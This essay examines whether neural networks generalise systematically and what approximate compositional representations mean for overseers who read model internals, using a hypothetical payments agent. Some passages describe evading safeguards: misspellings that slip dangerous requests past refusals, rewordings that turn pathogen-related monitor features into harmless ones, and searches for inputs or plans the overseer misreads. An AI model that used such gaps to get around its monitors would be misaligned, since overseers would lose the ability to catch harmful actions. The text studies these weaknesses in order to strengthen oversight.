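Success on a test means more when the combinations tested are less like those in training. Vegner and colleagues use a three-level scale Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic network can handle new combinations in which every word keeps a position it had somewhere in training. For example, it can handle a payment from Ann to Carol after seeing payments from Ann and payments to Carol, but never one from Ann to Carol. A quasi-systematic network can also do this for sentences inside other sentences, such as "Bill says that Ann has paid Carol". A strongly systematic network can also handle words in positions they never had in training, so it could pay Carol even if she had only appeared as a payer. Hadley considered this level the closest to human ability, but Vegner and colleagues find that many benchmarks test only the weaker levels.

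A network can also pass a test in a way the testers didn't intend. Vegner and colleagues describe a network trained on records of taxi journeys in Manhattan that predicted the next turn very well. But the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads, and the share of its routes that were valid fell sharply when researchers forced it to take detours.

Failures are just as ambiguous. Networks did badly on new sentence structures in the COGS benchmark, which requires them to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Other researchers then removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed how their variables were numbered, without changing their meanings. The same kinds of network did much better, so the notation had caused some of the failures.

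Testers rarely know what was in a commercial language model's training text, so they can't be sure that a combination is new. Vegner and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to networks they have trained themselves. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using random tokens, but that works only for rules that apply to meaningless words.

### Learning a small language from a few examples

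The best-known claim to have met the challenge with a behavioural test comes from Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on a great many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each problem is a tiny invented language in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. Goodale and Mascarenhas give an example of this kind (the colours here are arbitrary):

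| Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| fep | blue |
| kiki | green |
| dax blicket | red red red |
| fep blicket | blue blue blue |
| kiki blicket | ? |

The answer is "green green green", because "blicket" means "repeat three times". The network is an ordinary transformer that receives the examples and the question as one long string. In the next problem, "blicket" may mean something else, so memorising its meaning does not help. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network must interpret each new language using only the examples in its input. Language models pick up tasks from a prompt in much the same way.

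The main test used three operations: "thrice"; "after", which swaps the phrases on either side of it; and "surround", which puts one colour on both sides of another. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, and the network had to combine it with the operations. People did the same task without any special training. Lake and Baroni concluded that networks can achieve human-like systematicity when trained for it, and that this successfully addresses Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

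Goodale and Mascarenhas object that Lake and Baroni studied only behaviour, when the challenge was to explain systematicity. Lake and Baroni don't say why their training would guarantee systematic behaviour, or what produces it when it occurs. Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested whether the behaviour was systematic.

### Where the trained network fails

A later study tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. It kept the original examples and tried each of 100 new, randomly generated phrases with every assignment of words to colours. The network solved 51 phrases under every assignment and 25 under none. For the other 24, success depended on which word stood for which colour.

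One of the difficult phrases, translated into English, is "red surround yellow after yellow thrice", where yellow is the colour that appears only by itself in the examples. "Red surround yellow" means red, yellow, red, and "yellow thrice" means three yellows. "After" puts the three yellows first, so the answer is:

yellow yellow yellow red yellow red

The network gave the right answer in 46% of 4,320 assignments. Another 24% of its answers would be correct under a different grouping of the words, but the remaining 30% were wrong under any grouping. Yet it could handle "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice", which has the same structure. Accuracy varied with the held-out colour, from 62% for green to 16% for yellow.

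Neither Lake nor Baroni appears to have published a reply. In private correspondence, Lake suggested shuffling the examples, in case their order had caused the problem. Shuffling raised accuracy on the difficult phrase to 64%, but accuracy still depended on the held-out colour, with 76% for red and 41% for yellow. Goodale and Mascarenhas count the sensitivity to order as another failure, since the order of the examples does not affect what the words mean.

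They also replaced "thrice" with other numbers of repetitions. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a colour within this range, though less reliably as the number increased. It failed when the rule was to repeat a colour once or nine times, even when the examples contained the answer. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks on different mixtures of lengths. A network that had never seen operations with four discs couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it had seen shorter and longer ones.

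The failure at nine is the least surprising, because the network had never been trained to produce such a long answer. The failures at one and four are more serious, because limited memory can't explain them and a network with a variable for the number of repetitions should be able to use any value between those it was trained on.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* suggests why the network did well on the original test. The paper found that 179 of the 200 validation languages used a combination of operations that had already occurred among the 100,000 training languages, apart from the choice of words and colours. The network could therefore have memorised common combinations and used the examples only to work out which word stood for which operation. That would still require a form of binding, since the network has to attach a new word to a familiar operation each time, but not the ability to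 combine operations in new ways.

The same paper reports that, over ten runs of each question, accuracy fell to 41%, 52% and 54% in the three worst languages. In the worst language, the network often confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The word for "twice" appeared in only one example, which also contained the word for "thrice". A person who already knew the word for "thrice" could have worked out the word for "twice" from that example.

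These results show that one small network, trained on a narrow set of problems, learned something less general than the rules of the languages. They provide little evidence about large language models. Lake and Baroni did test GPT-4, which got 58% on their task, but that model dates from 2023 and its score isn't evidence about current models.

### The standard set by people

Some of the remaining disagreement is about how systematic people are. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, a 2025 article that Lake co-wrote, argues that researchers should judge networks and people by the same tests. It accepts that networks are still less compositional than people but describes the gap as "smaller than ever before". Modern language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training text, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves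 there are infinitely many primes.

People also make unsystematic mistakes. Like language models, they judge the logic of an argument less accurately when its content conflicts with what they know about the world. In Lake and Baroni's task, people rely on rules of thumb, and networks trained by meta-learning match the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models do.

The article nonetheless describes how misspellings, unusual capital letters or a change of tone can make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request. This should concern an overseer, because a model that refuses a request but grants it when a word is misspelled isn't applying a rule based on what the request means.

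*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* sets a stricter standard, which allows a system to make systematic errors, where it consistently applies a wrong assumption, but not erratic ones. For an overseer, this distinction matters more than the average score. An overseer can check every passive sentence if an agent always misreads them, but has no obvious place to look if the agent's errors depend on something as irrelevant as a colour. It isn't clear that people would meet this standard either. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to do better than the network on their new tests, but they haven't tested this.

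Lampinen (2026), in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, goes further and argues that people have no innate ability to manipulate symbols in the classical sense. They learn it with effort, mostly by using external systems such as written equations, and later do some of the steps in their heads. Lampinen reports that adults who have just been taught something new may generalise it systematically only 70–90% of the time. In one of Lampinen's own studies, people who had worked through examples of cyclic groups, the mathematics behind adding on a clock, did little better than chance on questions about the general rules.

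This is good evidence that formal reasoning is a learned skill, but weaker evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose main example was ordinary language. Someone who can't state the rules of clock arithmetic still understands both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn could also say that people have a systematic ability but sometimes fail to use it because they are tired or distracted. Goodale and Mascarenhas consider a similar defence of Lake and Baroni's network, but reject it because they found the failures in the version of the network meant to represent the underlying ability.

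### Larger and newer models

Lampinen also points to language models' recent results in mathematics. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system that wrote proofs in the formal language Lean performed at silver-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems that people had translated into Lean. A year later, several language models reached gold-medal level, including one that reasoned entirely in ordinary language. In 2026, general-purpose language models disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years, and the unit distance conjecture, open for about 80.

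The models can't have memorised solutions that nobody had found. Their success also refutes the idea that a system needs built-in symbolic machinery to do advanced mathematics. But systematicity means that a system with one ability also has related ones, and solving one very hard problem doesn't test that. To test it, researchers would have to take problems the model can solve, change details that shouldn't matter, and check whether it can still solve them.

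Newer models can also write out their reasoning before answering, whereas Lake and Baroni's network had to answer immediately. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, which criticises the network, argues that a systematic learner must be able to propose a rule, check it against the examples and correct it. It names the training of reasoning models as a breakthrough towards this. A model that writes out its reasoning could detect that its rule for "twice" contradicts an example. Its answers could then be systematic even if a single pass through its layers was not, and the overseer would have to look for the rule in the text as well as in the activations.

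Size seems to help too. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* calls scale "certainly a factor" in the compositional abilities of language models, and Yang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 with newer models fits this. But size can't be the only cause, because the newer models also had far more training data, and meta-learning makes even small networks more systematic.

Vegner and colleagues also describe measuring progress by how quickly a network learns. A systematic learner should need training data in proportion to the number of concepts, because it can combine each new concept with the old ones without more data. An unsystematic learner should need exponentially more data as the number of concepts grows. In one study of networks that generate images, the number of training steps grew exponentially with how far a new combination of concepts was from familiar ones.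 A network may thus score highly because it saw most combinations during training, and this is harder to rule out when training sets are larger.

### A compositional code without systematic abilities

Evidence from inside a network could settle some of these questions, but even a perfectly compositional code doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa made this point about symbol systems. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) recounts his example of a machine that writes sentences with the words John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the same sentences with the names swapped.

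The machine's code is compositional, because each sentence consists of reusable parts and its meaning depends on the parts and their arrangement. Yet the machine can represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Adding recursion, which lets a grammar build sentences out of other sentences, guarantees that a machine able to represent a sentence can also represent its negation, and the negation of that, but not that it can represent the sentence with the names swapped.

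A grammar can have this gap even when no word is confined to one position. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, describe a grammar that produces "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", although it uses both names as lover and as beloved. One such grammar would allow only "John loves John", "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Mary". It would pass a test that checked whether each name could fill each role.

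Aizawa (1997), in *Explaining Systematicity*, compared the dispute with explanations from the history of science. Ancient astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe could account for the apparent backward motion of some planets only by adding extra circles to their orbits. When the planets orbit the Sun, the backward motion follows without any addition. Phillips's review *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments* (2007) explains that both sides need such an addition, since a connectionist has to assume that the network is one of the systematic ones and a defender of symbols has to assume the same about the grammar.

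Defenders of symbols answered that they weren't adding anything, because their theory had always been limited to grammars that can produce every thought a person can have. *Analogy, Cognitive Architecture and Universal Construction* replies that this doesn't specify the principle that guarantees such a grammar. Hadley's reply to Aizawa, also called *Explaining Systematicity*, objected that many accepted scientific explanations would fail Aizawa's standard.

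Hadley may be right about explanation, but Aizawa's example is enough for an overseer's more practical problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums it up, neither kind of architecture ensures systematicity without further assumptions about how it processes information. In a trained network, training has to make those assumptions true, and it may leave gaps that no designer would have left. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, suggests that the real challenge is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is, which allows for degrees. One can ask the same question about a network and measure how systematic it is.

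### A lookup table that writes tensor products

A thought experiment shows how far the code and the behaviour can come apart. Suppose the first layers of a payments agent work as a lookup table with one row for every message in the training data. The row for "Ann pays Carol" contains

f(Ann) ⊗ r(payer) + f(Carol) ⊗ r(recipient)

and all the other rows use the same vectors for names and roles. The later layers can read any code of this form and make the right payment.

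On messages from the training data, this agent would pass all the tests of internal structure. A probe could read the recipient, and an interchange intervention could redirect the money. It would also pass McCoy and colleagues' test on withheld pairs, because they withheld the pairs only from the formula, not from the network's training. But if the training data never included "Carol pays Ann", the table has no row for it. The agent could then produce any code at all, even though it has a vector for each name and each role and could read the correct code if given it.

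Training is unlikely to produce such a table. Its rows would have to be consistent with one another without any common process to make them so, and a network that computed the code from its parts would need far less memory. A network could more plausibly compute the code by a process that is reliable only for the combinations it was trained on. To rule this out, researchers have to withhold some combinations from the network's own training. Wu and colleagues' small network passed such a test.

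In the opposite failure, the code is available but the network doesn't use it. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that learned tasks defined by a few hidden variables. Researchers could decode the variables from its activity, yet it failed on tasks that combined them in unfamiliar ways. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that took the decoded variables as input. Vegner and colleagues compare such cases with a child who understands something but doesn't show it in a particular test. Someone could wrongly conclude from the behaviour alone that the network had no such variables, or from the probe alone that it would succeed on the unfamiliar combinations.

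### Trusting a variable on unfamiliar inputs

The thought experiment and the transformer with unused variables would affect an overseer differently. Suppose an unfamiliar message tells the agent to pay Carol:

| What happens in the agent | The overseer reads | The money goes to |
|---|---|---|
| It stores and uses the right name | Carol | Carol |
| It stores the wrong name and uses it | Bill | Bill |
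| It stores the right name, but later layers ignore it | Carol | Bill |
| It works correctly, but the translation map no longer fits | Bill | Carol |

If the agent misunderstands the message and stores the wrong name, the reading still shows correctly where the money will go, so an overseer who compares it with the message can stop the payment. The dangerous case is when later layers don't use the variable, because the overseer sees the right name and approves a payment to somebody else. In the table, a translation map that no longer fits causes a false alarm, but it could also hide a mistake if the agent had stored the wrong name.

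An ordinary behavioural test checks whether the money goes to the right person. An agent can pay the right person without using the variable, so passing this test doesn't show that the reading is reliable. The overseer should also compare the reading with the payment the agent makes, using unfamiliar messages and no real money. This comparison doesn't require knowing who should have been paid, so a computer can run it on far more messages than people could label.

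Agreement could still be a coincidence if the agent uses one mechanism for familiar messages and another for unfamiliar ones. Phillips and Wilson (2016) propose a test for a similar problem in animals, in a commentary on Suzuki and colleagues' *Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls*. Japanese great tits have several combinations of a call that means "scan for danger" and one that means "approach the caller". A bird might understand "approach" through one process that all the combinations share, or through a separate process for each. If disrupting a process removes the bird's understanding of one combination but not the others, the combinations don't share that process.

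The equivalent for the payments agent is to find the recipient variable using ordinary messages, switch it off, and send the agent an unfamiliar kind of message, such as a scanned invoice. If the agent still pays the right person, it must be getting the name from somewhere else, and the overseer shouldn't rely on the variable for scanned invoices. If the payment fails, the agent probably needs the variable for scanned invoices too, although switching it off may have caused other damage.

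The choice of test messages matters as much as their number. If an overseer had tested Lake and Baroni's network on the difficult phrase with only green as the held-out colour, they would have expected 62% accuracy, but accuracy with yellow was 16%. Tests of a payments agent should therefore vary details that ought to make no difference, such as names, sentence order and spelling, and report the results for each variation separately. The overseer must still decide whether a new message resembles the tested ones. Li and colleagues' classifier, which predicts when an explanation holds, could help, but it also learns from tested inputs, so it may be least reliable for the messages that differ most from them.

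## What follows if representations are only approximately compositional

When McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS, 90.3% of the edits succeeded on average. Suppose an overseer gets a similar or better success rate for the recipient variable in the payments agent. Whether that is good enough depends on how the failures are distributed and what the overseer does with the variable. An occasional misreading does little harm if someone can still cancel the payment, but a mathematical proof that assumes the variable is read correctly can't allow any exceptions.

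### Average error and worst-case error

Scientists use approximate descriptions all the time. The ideal gas law describes a gas by its temperature, pressure and volume, leaves out the individual molecules, and is slightly wrong about every real gas. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, defined what it means for a simple model to describe a more detailed system approximately. In an exact causal abstraction, changing the network and then translating gives the same outcome as translating first. In an approximate one, the two outcomes can differ. With d for the distance between them, the error for an input x and a change c is

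e(x, c) = d(τ(N[c](x)), A[τ(c)](τ(x)))

The algorithm is an approximate abstraction with error α if e(x, c) is at most α for every input x and change c. If α is 0, the abstraction is exact.

The right distance depends on what the user cares about. For the amount of a payment, it could be the difference in dollars, so that $895 instead of $900 is a small error. For the recipient, the natural distance is 0 for the right name and 1 for a wrong one. A single failed replacement then makes the worst-case error 1, and almost any trained network would have at least one such failure.

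Beckers and colleagues therefore also define more lenient measures. One averages the error over inputs, weighted by their probability, and then takes the highest average for any intervention. Another measures the probability that an error exceeds some threshold. Interchange-intervention accuracy is more lenient than either, because it averages over interventions too. Suppose researchers insert ten names equally often, and the replacement always works for nine but only half the time for the tenth. The interchange-intervention accuracy is 95%, but the average error for the worst intervention is 50%.

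There may also be many ways to carry out the same intervention. For example, a room could average 70°F with one corner scorching and the rest freezing, though someone who sets a thermostat to 70°F doesn't worry about this. Beckers and colleagues allow for such cases by weighting each way of carrying out an intervention by its probability. This is reasonable for a room with a fan circulating the air, but less reasonable for an AI system if a fraudster or the training process is pushing the system towards the rare cases.

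### How an inexact code can give exact answers

A small error in a network's state can become a large error after translation, because two nearly identical states may translate into different names. Beckers and colleagues prove that the error can grow by a factor of up to k, the largest ratio of the distance between two states after translation to the distance between them before it. Smolensky's tensor products provide a simple example of how this can happen and why tests may not reveal it.

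Suppose Carol is the recipient of a payment, and Bill has n other roles in the message. He may have requested the payment, approved it, signed the invoice and written the message. Let A be the vector for Carol and B the vector for Bill, both of length 1 and at right angles. The role vectors also have length 1, and each of Bill's roles has a cosine of 0.3 with the recipient role r₁. The code for the message is

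T = A ⊗ r₁ + B ⊗ r₂ + … + B ⊗ rₙ₊₁

If the agent's later layers read the recipient with r₁ itself instead of the exact unbinding vector, each of Bill's roles leaks into the result:

T r₁ = A + 0.3n B

The agent then pays the person whose vector has the larger component.

| Bill's other roles | Carol's component | Bill's component | The agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Carol |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | Carol |
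| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | Carol |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 | Bill |

The agent makes no mistakes as long as Bill has at most three other roles, although the reading gets worse with each one. With a fourth, it sends the money to the wrong person. The failure also depends on Bill having all four roles. If four different people had them, each would have a component of only 0.3, well below Carol's. The agent therefore doesn't follow a symbolic rule, even though it behaves as if it did for most messages.

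The difference between the two largest components falls from 0.7 to 0.4 to 0.1 before the agent's answer changes, so measuring it would give an overseer a warning that the answers alone would not.

A more accurate reading can be worse for oversight, because to predict what the agent will do, the overseer must read the variable the same way the agent does, including the agent's mistakes. With the exact unbinding vector, the overseer would read "Carol" in all four cases. In the last case, the overseer would see Carol's name and approve the payment, but the agent would pay Bill.

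### Errors over many steps

An agent that handles a complicated payment may need to use its variables many times. If each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.903, and the steps are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is

0.903¹⁰ ≈ 0.36

The chance that all ten steps succeed depends heavily on the success rate of each step. At 97.8%, the rate for swapping two numbers in GPT-OSS's arithmetic problems, all ten would succeed 80% of the time.

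But the steps may not be independent. If single steps succeed on an average of 90.3% of messages, all ten steps could succeed on anywhere from 3% to 90.3% of them. The figure is 90.3% if the same 9.7% of messages cause every failure, and 3% if no two steps fail on the same message, because the failures then affect 97% of messages.

There are reasons to expect dependence between steps in both directions. An unusual message probably makes several steps harder at once, which would concentrate the failures in fewer messages. Errors can also build up, because a slightly wrong state after one step gives the next step a worse starting point. But a network may also remove small errors along the way. In the Carol and Bill example, a layer that picks the larger component and passes on a clean copy of that name removes the leak completely, unless it picks the wrong name.

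McCoy and colleagues' edits to whole phrases give a hint, because moving a phrase changes the roles of several words. Moving one adjective succeeded 98.0% of the time. If each word in a four-word phrase succeeded independently at that rate, the whole phrase would move correctly about 92% of the time. The actual rate was 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. These were still single edits, so researchers would have to test a whole sequence of ten steps to find out how reliable it is.

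### What an average can hide

Suppose the overseer's reading of the recipient is right 97% of the time. It could be right for all but 5% of the messages and have an accuracy of only 40% on those:

0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 40% = 97%

In a test with 1,000 random messages, the overseer would see about 30 errors. They would look random unless someone noticed what the messages had in common. Errors can cluster like this in real networks. When Li and colleagues partitioned inputs, they found that an explanation with a score of 78% failed mainly on inputs of one recognisable type.

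The 97% accuracy applies only as long as new messages resemble the test messages. If half of them came from the difficult group, accuracy would fall to 70%, and a fraudster who had identified the group could send only messages from it. A fraudster could also find a message that works without understanding the weakness. If 3% of messages produce a wrong reading, someone who tries 20 different messages has a 46% chance of finding at least one.

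Selection can favor plans that the overseer misreads, even when no one is trying to deceive the overseer. Suppose the agent drafts 20 plans and carries out the one that looks best according to the overseer's reading. A plan that looks good only because the reading is wrong has an advantage over the others. Training an agent until its readings look good has the same problem on a larger scale.

Researchers often interpret a language model by training a simpler network to imitate part of it and then reading features from the imitation, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) measured how much the wording of a request affects the features found this way, using imitations of five small open models. In the paper's main example, a request activates features related to cultivating a pathogen, which would lead an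 overseer to refuse it. After a small rewording with the same meaning, the most active features are about workplace culture, and the overseer would let the request through.

They compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording, measuring overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap is 1 if the sets are the same. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer was between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of imitation. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, it was between 0.05 and 0.38. An overlap of 0.05 means only about two of the 20 features stayed the same.

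Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the underlying model's next-word prediction in 21% of cases, so even a perfect reading would sometimes have changed. Stability also doesn't prove that a reading is good. Ladner and Althoff point out that an imitation with the same harmless features always active would be perfectly stable but useless.

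### Is the remainder noise?

The formula that McCoy and colleagues fitted to GPT-OSS leaves something out of each vector h:

h = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b + remainder

They consider whether the approximation is "merely noise" or helps the model combine strict rules with looser statistical patterns. They favour the second explanation and cite linguists who argue that much of the structure of language is a matter of degree. In "an old friend", for instance, "old" can mean aged, long-standing or some of each, and a code with one discrete filler per role cannot represent the mixture.

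A defender of exact symbols could argue, as a third explanation, that the remainder contains symbolic structure nobody has found yet. This explanation is not sharply distinct from the second. McCoy and colleagues note that tensor products can also hold a weighted blend of fillers in one role, so a richer formula might capture some matters of degree.

Most of the direct evidence suggests that the remainder is noise. The decoders that reconstructed sentences from a full stop's vector did better when the formula had removed the remainder. GPT-OSS lost at most 2.36 percentage points when it worked from the formula's vectors. In small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers. Average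 accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

But all these tasks have exact rules. Testing whether a model can put a sentence into the passive wouldn't reveal whether the remainder helps it judge how impatient a customer sounds. The evidence therefore shows only that the remainder isn't needed for rule-governed tasks, which both sides could accept.

A better test would use tasks that no short program can solve, such as judging a customer's tone or choosing the more plausible reading of an ambiguous sentence. Researchers would run the model with its original vectors, with the remainder removed, and with the remainder swapped for one from a different input. If the remainder is noise, the model should do about equally well in all three cases. If it supports an ability, removing it should make the model worse, and swapping it should push the answer towards the one that fits the other input. As a control,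 replacing the remainder with random vectors of the same size would show whether the model just needs vectors of the usual length.

If the remainder turned out to matter, researchers could add fillers and roles to the formula. If a few additions restored the model's performance on many tasks, the remainder was probably undiscovered symbolic structure. If every task needed its own long list of additions, the second explanation would be more convincing.

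If the part of a representation that a compositional description misses is noise, developers could remove it from the model's vectors while the model runs, which would make the model easier to interpret and perhaps more accurate. If that part supports some of the model's abilities, developers would have to give up those abilities or accept that something they can't interpret influences the model's decisions.

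### How much error each use can bear

Reading a variable tolerates errors better than any other use. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a month, of which 10 would go to the wrong person, and an overseer compares the recipient variable with the instructions in each message. If the reading is right 97% of the time, regardless of the message, the overseer should catch nearly all of the 10 but also flag about 300 correct payments. The false alarms are a nuisance, but a person can check about 310 payments much faster than 10,000.

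A second check can catch many of the wrong payments that the first one misses. If it misses a tenth of wrong payments, and its errors are independent of the first check's, only 0.3% get past both. But if the same strange messages cause both checks to fail, as many as 3% could get through. The second check should therefore use different information, such as the bank's record of who owns the account, rather than another reading of the same network.

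Errors are more dangerous when editing a representation than when reading one, because the agent acts on a faulty edit, whereas a faulty reading only misleads the overseer. If the edit changes a single payment, the overseer can still manage the risk by checking where the money will go before releasing it. An edit that gives the agent a new goal, however, affects every later decision, including those in situations nobody has tested.

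Wentworth's plan to rewrite an AI's goal shows how a small error can grow. An edit of the kind that McCoy and colleagues use subtracts one vector and adds another. If the vector for the old goal is slightly wrong, some of the old goal remains. Suppose a tenth of it does, so that the agent ranks its options by

score = new goal + 0.1 × old goal

Suppose the agent still gives the old goal a tenth as much weight as the new one. Option X scores 5 on the new goal and 0 on the old one, for a weighted total of 5. Option Y scores 4 on the new goal and 20 on the old one, for a weighted total of 6. The agent chooses Y, although X is better by the goal the overseer wanted. An agent that considers only a few ordinary options may never find one like Y. An agent that searches through millions is much more likely to find an option with an extreme score on the old goal, so the same error matters more as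 the agent becomes more capable.

Proofs are the least forgiving use. Unless the extracted program replaces the network, as Tegmark and Omohundro intend, a proof about the program says nothing about the network until someone bounds the difference between the two. Suppose the program gives the right recipient a score that is higher than any other by a margin m, and no score in the network differs from the program's by more than ε. The network is then sure to choose the right recipient if

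m > 2ε

since the right score can be lower by at most ε and a wrong one higher by at most ε. With a margin of 4 and a difference of at most 1.5, the proof carries over to the network. With a difference of up to 2.5, it might not. Here ε has to be a bound on the worst case, because a small average difference is compatible with a large one on the message that matters.

### Proofs that use an imperfect explanation

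Gross and colleagues tested how well explanations of real networks support such proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks put more attention on larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy the number with the most attention.

The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is is to run it on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. This doesn't require an explanation of how the network works, but it quickly becomes impossible for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the networks to write shorter proofs. For example, whether a network gets 17, 4, 52, 9 right follows from how it handles simpler sequences such as 17, 17, 52, 9 and 4, 4, 52, 9, so the proof doesn't need to check every combination of four numbers.

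For their proof to hold, Gross and colleagues had to assume that whatever their explanation of the network left out took the most damaging possible values. They then counted the inputs the network was still guaranteed to get right.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
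| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify the network's matrices further | 2 million | 28.3% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because the shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simplified versions that don't match them exactly. Some proofs guaranteed almost nothing until Gross and colleagues found better ways to limit the errors.

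The main obstacle was how small errors combine. The pattern that makes a network attend to larger numbers is the product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless, even though the pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest one in that part of the network.

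The example with Carol and Bill has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose Bill has four other roles, and each has a cosine of either 0.3 or −0.3 with the recipient role, at random. The leaks then usually cancel at least partly, and only one of the 16 combinations of signs gives Bill a component of 1.2. A proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for that combination, so it can't guarantee that Carol gets paid. Checking the signs would solve the problem, but it makes the proof longer, and a large network has vastly more signs to check. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-understandable explanation of why such errors cancel.

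If a network's representations are only approximately compositional, the part that a compositional description leaves out can invalidate a proven guarantee about the network's behaviour, even if that part is only noise and has no effect on the behaviour.

Researchers have since applied the same approach to small networks trained on other mathematical tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement with the same combined effect. The researchers used their explanation to build an idealised version of each network, then bounded the difference between it and the real one. The proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier teams had given conflicting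 explanations of such networks, and neither led to a useful guarantee. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) bounds the error of its explanation for one part of a network that does modular addition. The bound covers all inputs, and the time needed to compute it grows in proportion to the size of that part.

These proofs have an advantage over scores based on interventions, because a wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee and never to a false one. The program that checks the network must return a valid guarantee whatever explanation it receives, so an overseer could accept an explanation from an untrusted AI system. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues showed that with a translation map, a high score may come from the map instead of the network.

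### Bounds for parts of larger networks

Proving a property for every possible input may be too ambitious for larger networks, but researchers can try to prove it for all small variations of particular inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) did this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* for circuits in small image-recognition networks. They ran each network alongside the circuit that supposedly explains it and used a verification tool to prove that their outputs stay within a fixed tolerance of each other for every small change to the image.

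They compared these circuits with ones that a standard method had checked only on sample images. Across four sets of images, 9.5% to 46.5% of the standard circuits stayed within the tolerance for all small changes. All the verified circuits did, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. But on a set of small photographs, finding a verified circuit took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for the standard method. Current verification tools also can't handle the largest networks.

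The standard method often fixes everything outside the circuit at zero or at its average value. When Hadad and colleagues let these outside values vary over a realistic range, only 33% to 63% of the standard circuits stayed within the tolerance. An overseer who tests a recipient variable with the rest of the network frozen could similarly misjudge how it behaves when the rest is active.

Ladner and Althoff computed bounds on how much a language model's layer can differ from a simpler network that imitates it. For the first layer of GPT-2, they could usually prove that no number in the imitation's output was off by more than 1 under changes of wording. An error of 1 would be large, because the same changes shifted the model's own activations by similar amounts. In later layers, both the bounds and the largest errors they found were much worse, so overestimation by the verification tool doesn't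 fully explain the worse bounds.

Taking the bound into account when training the imitation reduced the bound by about 90% in a middle layer of GPT-2. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 after a change of wording. Each bound also covers just one layer, because the tools can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model. An overseer would need bounds that hold across all the layers between the message and the payment, where errors can combine.

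Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what typically happens, an approach the Alignment Research Center has taken. Its *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. For wide networks with random weights, this was much more efficient than running the network on random samples. Such estimates can allow for the fact that independent errors usually cancel, so they avoid the problem that made Gross and colleagues' bounds so loose. Trained networks are harder because training creates dependencies that the estimate has to account for. Even an accurate estimate of the average would not protect the overseer from a fraudster who looks for the one message in which Bill appears too many times.

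## Oversight tools that read model internals in practice

Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave, but developers already use tools that read its internal activity. These tools rely on very different amounts of structure. Some rely on the model having separate codes for people and properties, and a record of which property belongs to which person. Others search for a single pattern that accompanies bad behaviour, or translate the activity into English without specifying how the model stores information.

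### Reading propositions

Propositional probes come closest to reading symbols. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) describes how they are designed to recover simple statements from a model's activations. Given the input "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the probes should output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

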